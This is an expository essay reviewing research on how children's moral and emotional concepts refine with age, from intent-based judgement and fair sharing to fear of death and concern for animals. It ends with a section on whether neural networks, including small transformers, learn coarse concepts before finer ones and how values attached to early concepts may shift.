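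Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, looked for a change in children's moral concepts themselves. They noticed that adults judge wrongness and punishment differently. If two nannies each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day and only one baby dies, people tend to judge the two acts about equally wrong, but would punish the nanny who was looking after that baby much more. If children's moral judgement changed only because they got better at reading minds, both kinds of judgement should shift towards intention at the same time, since both require the same knowledge about the agent.

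The researchers tested 293 children aged 4 to 8 at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair, a boy throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs and breaks a mirror, and another boy throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the bin. The experimenter checked that the child knew what each boy wanted and what he did, then asked two yes-or-no questions about him, whether he should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy".

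Children's judgements of wrongness and deserved punishment did not shift together. In answers to the first moral question each child was asked, 34% of those asked about an accident called the agent naughty, while 53% said he should be punished. For failed attempts, more called him naughty (77%) than said he should be punished (56%). The 4-year-olds did not treat the two questions differently, but older children increasingly did. Cushman and colleagues added the gaps for the two kinds of story, and the total rose from 26 percentage points at age 5 to 46 at age 8.

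At age 4, then, children seem to have one coarse notion of being bad, which later splits into having done wrong and deserving punishment. The study's evidence is weakest at that age, because 28% of the 4-year-olds' responses came with a wrong answer about what had happened or what the character wanted. Cushman and colleagues excluded those responses, but including them changed the 4-year-olds' results by less than four percentage points.

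They propose that children first develop a concept of wrongness based on intention, and that this concept then limits what they think deserves punishment. Older children were less likely to punish accidents, and controlling for children's naughtiness judgements removed 98% of that age difference. Controlling for punishment judgements removed only 27% of the age difference in naughtiness judgements. With the first story alone, the figures were 75% and 28%. These results suggest that naughtiness judgements change first, but each child was tested only once, so they can't show that any particular child changed one judgement before the other.

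The researchers randomized the order of the questions, which gives better evidence. When children were first asked whether the accidental wrongdoer was naughty, 30% then said he should be punished. When they were asked about punishment first, 52% said so. So thinking about naughtiness made children more lenient about punishment. This effect was clear at ages 6 to 8, marginal at 5 and absent at 4. Asking about punishment first made almost no difference to how many children called him naughty (24%, against 27%).

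A less interesting possible explanation for the gap between the two questions is that some children take "Should he be punished?" to mean "Will he get into trouble?" Many children do get into trouble for breaking mirrors by accident, so this would explain why children's answers about punishment depend on the outcome. It explains less well why answering the other question first makes such a difference, unless doing so also changes how children understand the punishment question.

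The failed attempts are harder to fit into a general shift from outcome to intention. When the first story they heard was a failed attempt, about 70% of children at every age condemned it, even though nothing bad had happened. Cushman and colleagues suggest that young children react to certain kinds of act, such as pushing a person, without having a general idea that wrongness depends on intention. They condemn an attempted push because it is still a push. An accident involves no such act, but children who also respond to bad outcomes will condemn it too. On this account, young children condemn people based on a few features like these, and later learn a reason to excuse those who cause harm by accident.

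Two earlier experiments relevant to this suggestion had conflicting results. In one, young children mostly thought it acceptable to hit an animal that likes being hit, but in the other, they mostly thought it wrong to hit a person who cannot feel hurt. The pattern for failed attempts also depended on the order of the stories. Among children who heard the failed-attempt story after the accident story, the younger ones condemned the attempt much less often than the older ones. Cushman and colleagues think the accident story had drawn the younger children's attention to outcomes, but they had not predicted the effect and call their explanation tentative.

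Gavin Nobes and colleagues argued instead, in 2009, that children as young as 3 already judge by what the agent had in mind, but assume that anyone who causes an accident must have been careless. In one of their stories, a girl drops a puppy either because she is holding it with one hand or because it jumps out of a secure grip. Preschoolers condemned her less in the second version. If Nobes is right, children's values hardly change, and they learn instead that careful people can have accidents. Cushman and colleagues reply that the girl also does less to cause the fall when the puppy jumps, so children who judge only by who caused the harm would give the same answers.

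To test what children assume when they have little information, Proft, Waddington and Koymen (2025) showed 216 German-speaking 5-year-olds bad outcomes caused by someone whose face was smiling, shocked or blank. When the face was blank, the children were at chance in the first of three studies and concluded that the act was an accident in the other two. So 5-year-olds do not generally assume malice. But this does not test Nobes's proposal, because someone can be careless without meaning any harm.

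The wording of the question also affects the judgements. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) reused stories from earlier experiments with children aged 4 to 8 and with adults. When asked the original question, whether the act was acceptable, even the adults judged mostly by outcome. When the question was rephrased, the youngest children gave intention and outcome about equal weight, and children from age 5 or 6 relied mainly on intention. An outcome-based answer in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a child lacks the concept of an innocent accident.

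Some of the shift may come from how many steps the child has to reason through. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) point out that excusing someone who trips requires only seeing that they did not mean to do it. To excuse someone who acts on a false belief, the child must first work out that the belief made the outcome unintended, and then that this makes the act less bad. In their study, the judgements of 5- and 7-year-olds, but not of adults, were more sensitive to intentions than to beliefs. Two further studies found that children could take false beliefs into account much as they did intentions, but often did not do so spontaneously. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that even toddlers evaluate characters with false beliefs by what they were trying to do, well before they can connect beliefs and social behaviour in verbal tasks.

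If children can make the basic distinction that early, the change at school age may mostly be in how readily they use it. Cushman and colleagues can accept that better reasoning about minds plays a part, but they argue that it can't explain why judgements of naughtiness change more than judgements of punishment. None of the studies just described tested for that difference.

The shift in punishment also appears outside hypothetical stories and among children who are not American or northern European. Arini (2025), in *Cognitive and affective processes in children's third party punishment*, let 123 children aged 5 to 11 in Colombia and Spain punish transgressors they believed to be real. From about age 7, the children punished failed attempts to do wrong more harshly than accidents.

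### Counting and fair shares

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I should but I won't*, found that children aged 3 to 8 said that they and others should share equally, and expected that others had shared equally with them. Yet when the children had stickers to share, they did not generally share them equally until they were 7 or 8, and three-year-olds kept most of them. The obvious explanation is that they wanted the stickers, but some of them may instead have been unable to work out what an equal share was.

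*Solving the knowledge-behavior gap* (Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues, 2016) tested the second possibility with children aged 2½ to 5½. In the first experiment, 73 children divided toys between two stuffed animals, so they had nothing to gain from an unfair split. Each child had one trial with four toys and one with six. In the second experiment, 92 children divided stickers between themselves and a sad puppet. Afterwards the researchers asked each child to put a certain number of toy ducks into a pond. Children who could reliably give the right number, up to six, understood that counting tells you how many things there are. Many others could recite the numbers but gave the wrong number of ducks.

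Children split the toys equally in 68% of trials and the stickers in 56%. With age held constant, the odds of an equal split were about three times as high for proficient counters in the first experiment, where the result was borderline, and nearly five times as high in the second. Age no longer predicted equal splitting once the researchers took counting into account.

Chernyak and colleagues also looked at the 81 trials in which children divided the stickers unequally. The children gave away too many in 42 of these and kept too many in 39, which counts against selfishness. But they may not have been aiming for equality. A child who dropped each sticker into a box at random would also err equally often in both directions, and would split the stickers equally about a third of the time.

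In later experiments, reported in *Explaining early moral hypocrisy*, Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2019) found that preschoolers who had shared unequally tended to say that they had shared fairly, and that counting ability again accounted for the age difference in sharing. In a second experiment, counting ability was unrelated to whether children knew that they ought to share equally. This is the most useful result of the series on what happens to values, because it separates the standard of equal sharing from the counting skill needed to meet it.

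These are still correlations, and good counters could differ from other children in many ways. *A counting intervention promotes fair sharing in preschoolers* (2022), by the same three researchers, covers 316 children aged 2½ to 5½ and tests whether counting itself matters. The children shared stickers, spent five minutes on either a counting activity or a control activity, and then shared again. Those who had practised counting improved their sharing. Counting ability was also related to fair sharing when the researchers controlled for age, working memory and cognitive control, but neither working memory nor cognitive control was.

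UC Irvine's *UCI-led study shows sharing behavior among young children may be related ...* (2022) describes the two studies in more detail. In the first, with 97 children, the activity used cards with animals on them and helped children who had not yet mastered counting, especially the older ones, though the researchers call these analyses exploratory. In the second, with 219 children, they made the activity more like the sharing task and asked children to count the stickers while sharing them for the second time. Five minutes is too short for most children to learn how counting works, so the improvement may come from being reminded to count at the right moment and isn't evidence that the children had acquired a finer concept of number. Still, sharing can become fairer within minutes, which would be surprising if the only obstacle were how much children cared about fairness.

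In a preregistered study, *Dissociable Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors*, Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak (2022) found the same correlation with larger numbers of stickers. Each of 85 children aged 3 to 5 divided ten stickers with a puppet. The children also did a helping task in which a puppet needed exactly five of ten stickers to finish a puzzle. Counting ability predicted how close children came to an equal split, but not how close they came to giving the five stickers the puzzle needed. When helping, 13% gave exactly five, compared with 34% when sharing. Counting therefore does not make children more precise in every task that involves a number of objects. Perhaps children count when they compare two people's shares but hand over plenty when they help.

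Difficulty with counting can't fully explain unfair sharing. Many children count well by 5, but the children in the study by Smith and colleagues did not share equally until 7 or 8. The younger ones also correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, which a counting error would not easily explain. Smith and colleagues conclude that as children get older, they give the norm more weight when following it means giving something up. The two findings are compatible if a child needs both the skill to find the equal split and enough motivation to choose it. The sad puppet in Chernyak's experiments may have provided some of that motivation.

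Counting can also change which animal children think is nicer. In *Counting promotes proportional moral evaluation in preschool-aged children*, Chernyak, Turnbull and colleagues (2020) showed 130 preschoolers pairs of animals that gave away stickers and asked which was nicer. In one pair, the first animal had eight stickers and gave away two, and the second had two and gave away one. For this pair, 90 children chose the animal that gave more and 38 chose the one that gave a larger share. Across all four kinds of pair, children rated the poorer animal more favourably if they had counted both what each animal started with and what it gave. Counting only the starting amounts did not have this effect. Children also rated the poorer animal more favourably when a single piece of playdough replaced the stickers, so they can reach the same judgement without counting.

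The results do not clearly show that counting taught the children to judge generosity by proportion. The effect did not vary reliably with the kind of pair, and in one kind both animals gave away exactly half, so someone who judged purely by proportion would have no reason to prefer the poorer one. The prompts may instead have made children more sympathetic to whichever animal had less, but then counting the starting amounts alone should have been enough to produce the effect.

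### Which fate fits each case?

The children Wimmer and colleagues tested probably based their condemnation of lying on the intent to deceive, even when they still used the word "lie" more broadly. That judgement stayed the same as their meaning of the word narrowed, although from the outside it looks as though a category split and only one part kept the value. This resembles Villarroel's finding that children object to damaging plants before they know that plants are alive.

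Accidental harm comes closest to a real split in a concept. Young children condemn both deliberate and accidental harm, although even 4-year-olds condemn deliberate harm more, and as they get older they increasingly condemn only deliberate harm. This describes their judgements of naughtiness well, but their judgements about punishment still depend partly on the harm itself. The same child's judgements can therefore follow the refined concept or partly keep to the old one, depending on whether the researcher asks about naughtiness or punishment. If Nobes is right about carelessness, however, the child valued the same thing all along and was mistaken about the facts.

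When children learn to count, their commitment to equal sharing stays the same and they get better at applying it. A 3-year-old who endorses equal sharing but gives away three of her four stickers doesn't have to revise that value when she learns to count, because a three-to-one split was never what "equal" meant. Kripke and Putnam's view of reference would predict this. It works here because arithmetic fixes the standard. Judging generosity is different, because counting reveals two standards, the amount given and the share given, and arithmetic doesn't determine which of them makes someone nicer.

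## Do children's feelings change when they learn the biology of death and of animals?

When a concept changes, feelings such as fear, sympathy and disgust may change with it less than moral judgements do. For example, many people still fear spiders they know are harmless. Researchers have studied children's fear of death, their concern for the animals people eat, and their attitudes to reptiles and amphibians. The relationship between concept and feeling seems to differ in each case.

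### Fear of death

Children who confuse death with sleep gradually learn a biological concept of death. *Children's and adults' understanding of death* (Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018) describes the five ideas that make up this concept and reviews the ages at which most children learn each one.

| Part of the concept | What the child understands | Usual age |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Death is permanent | about 5 |
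| Inevitability | Everyone will die one day | about 5 |
| Universality | All living things die | 6 to 7 |
| Cessation | The body and the mind stop working | 6 to 7 |
| Causality | Death comes from a breakdown of the body | 8 to 10 |

Children realise that a dead person's body has stopped working before they realise that thoughts and feelings stop too. They also understand the causes of death in plants several years before they understand them in people.

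Unlike Barrett and Behne, Slaughter and Griffiths (2007), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, measured children's fear of death as well as their understanding of it. They interviewed 90 children aged 4 to 8 about both, and asked parents how anxious the children were in general. Children with a more mature understanding were less afraid of death, even when the researchers controlled for age and general anxiety. These controls matter because older children know more about death and may be calmer anyway, and an anxious child may fear death only because they fear most things.

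It isn't obvious why learning the biology of death should make children less afraid of it. A girl who understands that death is inevitable knows that she and her parents will die, which could frighten her more. Learning about cessation, the fact that dead people feel nothing, could comfort her if she had worried that they were cold or lonely. In that case her values haven't changed, because she is still afraid of being cold and lonely but no longer thinks that death involves either. An overall measure of understanding can't test this explanation, because it combines ideas that could raise fear with ideas that could lower it.

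The correlation also can't show that understanding reduces fear. Frightened children may avoid asking about death, and their parents may avoid bringing it up, so fear could slow learning. Or parents who talk about death calmly may teach their children the biology and also reassure them. Controlling for general anxiety doesn't rule out either possibility, since a child can fear death without being generally anxious. Slaughter and Griffiths say only that their data give "some empirical support" to the common belief that talking about death in biological terms is the best way to relieve children's fear.

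Religion is another possible common cause. Panagiotaki and colleagues gave Slaughter and Griffiths's interview to 93 British children aged 4 to 11 and 43 adults. By age 10, many children gave both biological and supernatural explanations of what happens to the dead, and whether they did so was related to their parents' religious and spiritual beliefs. A child might say that a dead woman can't see because her body has stopped working, but that she still misses her children. The interview gives higher scores for more biological answers, so this child may score lower than a younger child who has learned less. Believing in heaven could also make death less frightening, and believing in hell could make it more so. The children in Slaughter and Griffiths's study were no older than 8, but Panagiotaki and colleagues cite American research that found such mixed explanations from age 4.

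A better test would teach the biology of death to some children, chosen at random, and measure every child's fear of death before and after the lessons. Nobody seems to have published one. *Communication about HIV and death* (2017) provides the closest later evidence. It studied mothers in a programme in rural South Africa who told their primary-school-aged children about their own HIV infection. Some of the children then asked about death. After the programme, these children had almost the same scores for problems such as anxiety and low mood as those who had not asked (51.5 against 50.5). But the children chose whether to ask, and the scores measure general mental health, not fear of death or understanding of it.

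### Do children know what meat is?

A young child may like hot dogs and apples and think of both simply as food. She may also love pigs. Her love of pigs conflicts with her liking for hot dogs only if she knows that hot dogs can be made from pigs.

Many young children don't know that meat comes from animals. Hahn, Gillogly and Bradford (2021), in *Children are unsuspecting meat eaters*, tested 176 children aged 4 to 7 in the southeastern United States. The children put pictures of 13 foods into a furry box if the food came from an animal and a green, leafy box if it came from a plant. About 41% put bacon in the plant box, 40% put hot dogs there, and 38% put chicken nuggets there, even though "chicken" is in the name. The 4- and 5-year-olds did no better than guessing on any of the meats. The 6- and 7-year-olds did better than guessing on every food except French fries, which 47% of all the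 children thought came from an animal.

In a second task, the children put pictures of things that are OK to eat into a plastic mouth and everything else into a bin. Most of them put the cow (77%), the pig (73%) and the chicken (66%) in the bin, but only 33% put the fish there. Even the older children binned the cow and the pig more often than chance. These answers are hard to interpret. The experimenter said the mouth was for things that are OK to eat, but also that it was for things people eat, so a child could have been making a moral judgement or a factual one. Children who know what a hamburger is might also reasonably think that a whole cow isn't food.

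A child may know that bacon comes from a pig without knowing that the pig was killed for it. Hahn and colleagues point out that a child who hears that hamburgers come from cows may think cows produce them the way trees produce apples. In earlier interviews, some American schoolchildren did not know that meat is the flesh of dead animals, and others thought the animals had died naturally. Many parents avoid the subject, partly because they fear their children will refuse to eat meat.

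Once a girl learns that people kill pigs to make bacon, her concern for pigs might extend to bacon, so that she disapproves of eating it. Or she might keep eating bacon and come to care less about pigs. She might also disapprove at first, then some years later accept eating bacon and care less about pigs.

### Does concern extend to meat?

Children in several Western countries seem to care about animals more than adults do, at least when researchers ask them to compare animals with people. The Vegan Society's *Developing the Future Normal* describes an experiment by Wilks and colleagues in which participants had to decide whom to save in a hypothetical boating accident. Children were less likely than adults to put humans and dogs ahead of pigs. McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* that the adults would save one human over 100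 pigs, and that researchers have replicated the difference between children and adults in Poland.

This concern extends to eating meat by about age 10, although less firmly than some summaries suggest. McGuire and colleagues asked 289 people in the UK how okay it is to eat animals. Only 20% of the 9- to 11-year-olds thought it was not okay, while 39% thought it was okay and 41% chose one of the two answers in between. By comparison, 70% of those aged 12 to 17 and 56% of adults thought it was okay.

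Children of this age also distinguish meat from other animal products. A 2022 news release from the University of Exeter reports that 89% of children and 94% of adults in an earlier study thought it was okay to eat things such as eggs and milk. Luke McGuire, who led the research, says the two groups agree because producing these foods doesn't involve killing the animals. If so, the children object to killing animals, not to using them. Many children probably don't know what happens to dairy calves and male chicks, and learning this might also change their judgement of milk and eggs.

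Children who become vegetarian on their own are the clearest examples of concern for animals extending to meat. Hussar and Harris (2010), in *Children who choose not to eat meat*, interviewed 6- to 10-year-olds who had given up meat although their families ate it. All of them cited animal suffering as a reason, unlike children from vegetarian families and children who ate meat. But they did not condemn other people for eating meat.

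These children are unusual, so they can't show how an ordinary child responds to learning what meat is. McGuire, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attempts to Stop Eating Meat*, surveyed a broader group, 1,063 people in the UK aged 18 to 26. Nearly half said they had thought, before finishing school, about giving up meat, and about half of those had done so, if only for a few days. In a longer follow-up survey, people remembered first thinking about it at about age 11, on average. Some described a moment of discovery, such as "I realised I was eating an animal". Those who remembered being disgusted as children by the idea of what meat was had first thought about giving it up at a younger age.

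In the follow-up survey, about 90% of those who had stopped eating meat said they later ate it again, mostly because of taste, health, convenience or other people. Relatively few said they had changed their minds about the morality of eating meat. Parents' support was the best predictor of whether someone had managed to stop. Diet is therefore a poor measure of a child's attitude to meat, because a 10-year-old who disapproves of it may have little choice about what they eat. These findings rest on memories from up to two decades earlier, and people who are disgusted by meat now may exaggerate how disgusted they were at 7.

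### Does concern later narrow to fit the habit?

Speciesism is the belief that an individual's moral worth depends on its species. *The Development of Speciesism* (McGuire, Palmer and Faber, 2022) found that people of different ages disagreed about how well humans should treat pigs, but not about dogs. On a scale from 1 to 5, English 9- to 11-year-olds gave pigs an average of 4.5, saying that humans should treat them about as well as other humans. People aged 18 to 21 gave pigs an average of 4.0, and older adults 4.2. The children were also almost evenly divided on whether a pig, cow or chicken belonged with food or with pets, while the older adults chose food by 132 to 32.

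The concept "animal" seems to split into pets and farm animals, with only pets keeping the full concern, but the attitude may be changing the concept rather than the reverse. Hahn and colleagues cite research showing that people attribute fewer mental abilities to animals they eat, such as cows, than to animals they don't, such as lions. They also describe an experiment in which adults randomly assigned to eat beef then expressed less moral concern for animals, and judged them less capable of suffering, than adults assigned to eat nuts. This is the best causal evidence that eating meat can reduce concern, although one meal in adulthood is very different from a childhood of eating meat.

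If eating meat has this effect over years, vegetarians should not show the same change with age. *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026) compared 571 Germans aged 8 to 74. Among the children, meat-eaters and vegetarians (including vegans) judged eating meat about equally negatively. From about age 10, meat-eaters were more likely to call it okay than not okay. Their approval rose fastest at around 14, and their speciesism at around 17. Vegetarians disapproved of eating meat at every age, and their speciesism stayed low. The estimated ages are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 24 for the fastest rise in approval.

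Some of the gap between the groups probably comes from self-selection. Teenagers who care most about animals may become vegetarian, which would raise average approval among the remaining meat-eaters even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers also recruited some adults through vegetarian forums, whose members presumably have strong views. But self-selection can't explain the British figures, which combine all diets and still show approval rising from 39% among children to 70% among teenagers.

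It also seems unlikely that today's children simply belong to a kinder generation. If each generation cared more about animals than the last, 18- to 21-year-olds should want pigs treated better than older adults do, but they wanted them treated worse. Teenagers in the 2025 study likewise scored higher on speciesism than adults. Unlike the 2022 study, the 2025 study found no difference between children and adults, but its estimate for children was much less precise. None of these studies interviewed the same children repeatedly, so none can show how any individual changes.

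In 2023 the psychologists Jared Piazza, Victoria Simpson and Luke McGuire proposed an explanation that combines both kinds of change. They suggested that young children feel little conflict about eating meat because they don't know how people produce it. In their account, when children find out, usually in adolescence, they can either eat less meat or find ways to justify eating it. Justifications do change at about that age. In the 2025 study, teenagers and adults were more likely than children to say that eating meat is natural, necessary, or acceptable if the slaughter is humane, rather than mention animal welfare. They were not reliably more likely to say that meat tastes nice.

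Knowledge is the weak point in this account. Hahn and colleagues' 6- and 7-year-olds already did better than chance on questions about where meat comes from, several years before approval rises. The knowledge that matters would therefore have to be about slaughter or factory farming, and none of the studies comparing ages reports how much each child knew about these. McGuire and colleagues included a pilot test of such knowledge in their 2025 survey but did not report the results there. Some narrowing also appears to begin too early for such knowledge to explain it. Hahn and colleagues mention a study in which 4-year-olds judged killing an animal and killing a person similarly, but slightly older children began to prioritize human lives.

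Teenagers could also learn to approve of eating meat without feeling a conflict. Bagus and colleagues point out that they may pick up the attitude from their friends. Carter, Faber and McGuire (2025), in *Values Over Virtues*, argue that children learn to eat some animals while caring about others by seeing how important food is in their culture. I think the evidence supports the claim that most meat-eaters' judgements narrow, but it is much weaker support for the claim that their own meat-eating causes the narrowing.

 

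### Reptiles and amphibians

Reptiles and amphibians are among the animals that children like least. In *What Can We Do for Amphibians and Reptiles at Schools?*, Chyleńska and Rybska (2019) started from the idea that it is harder to create positive attitudes to these animals without correct knowledge. They designed lessons for Polish students aged 10 to 15 and tested them in ten schools.

Many students classified the animals by skin and habitat. About a fifth thought slugs were amphibians, because they are slimy, and about half thought salamanders were reptiles, because they look like lizards. In the lessons, students felt samples of wet and dry habitats, worked out which features would help an animal live in each, built models of skin and sorted pictures of native species. They also met a live bearded dragon and fire-bellied toads.

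The lessons barely changed how the students classified animals. Their average score on a questionnaire was 12.6 out of 34 a month before the lessons and 12.9 a month after, a difference well within chance. The share who thought that salamanders were reptiles went from 53% to 50%, and the share who thought that slugs were amphibians went from 21% to 22%. In a control group, which had ordinary lessons on the subject, the average score fell from 13.3 to 12.0. The lessons may therefore have prevented a decline, but the number of students who completed the questionnaire fell from 384 to 200 in the main group and from 117 to 88 in the control group, and a change in who answered could have produced either group's result.

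Chyleńska and Rybska nevertheless conclude that attitudes improved. Before the lessons, some students asked why anyone should protect animals. Afterwards, the students' new questions included how to make a place for the animals near the school. In interviews before the lessons, students talked about protecting individual frogs, for example by telling others not to kill them. In interviews afterwards, some talked about protecting habitats and suggested setting up a reserve.

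These answers are encouraging, but the researchers did not use a separate attitude scale, so they did not measure how much the students liked the animals. The students may also have talked about habitats because they had just had a lesson on them. The evidence suggests that they became more interested in protecting the animals while still classifying them in much the same way, but it doesn't establish that they felt less disgust.

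If their feelings did improve, the live animals could be the reason. Chyleńska and Rybska cite research in which direct contact improved attitudes even to poisonous and venomous animals. There was no group that had the same lessons without the animals, so we can't separate the effect of contact with the animals from the effect of learning about them.

Another reason better classification might not help is that it may not address what the child dislikes. A child who dislikes frogs because they are slimy has no reason to like them more on learning that they are amphibians and that slugs are not. Learning that moist skin lets a frog take in oxygen might do more, since it changes what the child thinks about the sliminess. Chyleńska and Rybska suggest something like this but did not test it separately.

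### Which changes first, the concept or the feeling?

The three cases differ both in the order of the changes and in how much the studies can say about causes.

| Case | What changed first | Evidence about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death | Unknown, because the researchers interviewed each child once | A correlation, with controls for age and general anxiety |
| Concern for animals people eat | Basic knowledge of where meat comes from, then, years later, greater approval of eating it | Comparisons between age groups, and one experiment on adults |
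| Attitudes to reptiles and amphibians | Interest in protecting them, with little change in classification | Lessons with a control group, but heavy dropout and no attitude scale |

The Polish study has the best design for a causal claim, because the researchers changed what the students were taught and tested them before and after. But its measure of attitudes is too weak to support one. Unlike Keil with his raccoon stories, Slaughter and Griffiths measured fear and understanding in the same children, but they did not try to change either.

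Meat may be the easiest case to study better, because most children eventually find out what it is without researchers having to tell them. Researchers could ask the same children every year from age 4 what bacon is, whether it is okay to eat it, and how well people should treat pigs. If learning extends children's concern for pigs to eating bacon, their disapproval should rise soon after they learn that people kill pigs for it. If the habit of eating bacon later narrows that concern, only the children who keep eating it should start to say that people can treat pigs less well.

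## Do neural networks learn coarse concepts first and refine them later?

Neural networks often learn coarse concepts first and refine them later. A network that learns about living things from examples usually separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, and there is an exact mathematical explanation of this order for one simple kind of network. Language models also learn some broad categories of words first, although some of their internal features develop from the specific to the abstract. The effect of refinement on a value learned earlier depends largely on whether the network keeps its old distinctions when it adds new ones.

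### Why the broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and must predict its properties. The network has one hidden layer between input and output, and the activity of that layer is its representation of the item. The network is linear, meaning each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A network without the hidden layer could compute the same things, but it would learn them in a different order.

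Their smallest data set has four items and seven properties. All four items share one property, which we can take to be growing.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition breaks this table into four patterns, or modes. Each mode links a contrast among the items to the properties that go with it, and its singular value, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. The mode for what all four items have in common has s = √7, or about 2.65. The mode for the contrast between animals and plants has s = √3, or about 1.73. The modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have s = 1.

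Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns each mode along its own curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is how strongly the network has learned the mode after t passes through the data, and a₀ is its small initial strength. A larger time constant τ means slower learning. The curve stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1), so a mode with a larger s rises sooner.

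Saxe and colleagues' simulation uses τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.0001, and multiplies the whole table by a constant, so the network learns every mode faster but in the same order. Without that constant, the network is halfway to learning the items' shared features at time 1.9, the animal–plant contrast at 2.8, and the two finest contrasts at 4.6.

| Time | Common to all four | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon, oak or rose |
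|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 25% | 1% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 91% | 10% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At time 3.5 the network has a coarse concept of an animal. Its output for "flies" is 0.53 for the canary, 0.43 for the salmon and 0.02 for the oak, although none of its examples included a flying salmon. By time 6 the output is 0.97 for the canary and 0.03 for the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to children's belief that worms have bones, which children can't have learned from experience. A network without a hidden layer never makes such errors, because it learns all its modes at nearly the same rate.

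The order depends on the data, however, and networks don't always learn broad distinctions first. If the groups at a finer level differ sharply enough from one another, that level has the larger singular values and the network learns it first. A category with too few members or too few shared properties may be indistinguishable from noise, in which case the network never learns it.

The theory also fits only some kinds of conceptual change. The network learns to tell its items apart step by step, much as a child might learn to tell birds from fish. But it learns what animals and plants have in common before it learns how they differ, whereas children start with separate concepts of the two and merge them years later.

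### What happens to a value attached to the early concept?

Saxe and colleagues did not study values, but we can use their formulas for an illustration. Suppose the value a network gives an item is a weighted sum of the network's hidden activity for that item. This linear readout is like a linear probe, except that it produces the network's own evaluation. Suppose also that someone trains the readout at time 3.5 to give animals +1 and plants −1, without changing the representation, and that the readout stays fixed afterwards.

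In the theory, an item's representation has one coordinate for each mode, equal to √a(t) times the item's position on that contrast. On the animal–plant contrast, the canary and the salmon are at ½ and the oak and the rose are at −½. At time 3.5, a(t) for this mode is 1.58, so the coordinate is 0.63 for the animals and −0.63 for the plants. The readout therefore multiplies this coordinate by 1.59 and gives the others zero weight.

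As training continues, the animal–plant coordinates move slightly further apart, to 0.66 and −0.66, and the values move with them, to 1.05 and −1.05. The network also learns to tell the canary from the salmon, but along a coordinate that the readout doesn't use, so both get the value of "animal".

More generally, suppose a concept with representation h splits into two concepts with representations h + d and h − d. A linear readout with weights w gives them the values w·h + w·d and w·h − w·d. These are equal only if w·d is zero, meaning that d is at right angles to w.

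Now suppose later training also rotates the representation by 30 degrees, which mixes the animal–plant coordinate with the canary–salmon one, while the readout does not change.

| Case | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the readout is trained | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After refinement, old directions kept | 1.05 | 1.05 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| After refinement and a 30-degree rotation | 0.34 | 1.47 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

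The network now assigns the salmon four times the value of the canary, though nobody trained it to. A rotation in the opposite direction would have given the canary the higher value. Either rotation leaves the distances between the items' representations the same, so a researcher who checked only which items the network represents as similar would miss the change.

In the theory, the directions stay fixed during a single training run that starts with almost nothing learned. But Saxe and colleagues warn that their solution does not apply to a network that has already learned a lot when training begins, as is the case for a language model entering post-training. They also show that many different hidden representations can produce the same outputs, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the old directions are unchanged.

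The learner's examples also matter. Saxe and colleagues give a formula for how far the network extends a new property from one item to another, based on how similarly it represents them. Suppose the network learns at time 3.5 that the canary has the new property "good". It then rates the salmon at 0.91 and the oak at 0.24. If it learns this only after it has fully separated the four items, the ratings are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak.

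If the readout learned at time 3.5 and the directions both stay fixed, the salmon still ends up at 0.83, against 1.11 for the canary. So a value learned early spreads more widely, and most of that spread remains after refinement. If children worked this way, a child who came to love canaries at three would later be fonder of fish than one who came to love them at ten. This could be tested, though children keep getting new evidence about fish.

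### Does this happen in language models?

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) connects the theory to networks that predict text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...". It had learned the broad classes of animals and plants after 20 passes through the data, and it learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

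Their mathematical argument applies Saxe's result to a table of which words can follow which contexts. It assumes that mistakes are measured by squared error, but language models normally use cross-entropy, and the researchers have no proof for that measure. In another of their experiments, which had no hierarchy of classes, the network learned two common classes before two rare ones. A broad distinction that rarely matters for predicting text could therefore be learned late.

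Other experiments on language learning find a similar order. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer on an invented grammar with three levels of word categories. The model learned the most general categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the most specific by step 134,000. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that language models learn abstract classes first and in distinct stages. The training data and objective stay the same throughout, so the stages must come from changes inside the model. These results mostly concern grammar, and concepts such as harm or honesty may develop differently.

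The order of learning also seems fairly consistent across models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared when models from four families reached set levels of accuracy on a range of tasks. The orderings had an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, and models usually mastered a composite task after its components. Two models that receive the same value training at the same stage may therefore learn those values over similar concepts.

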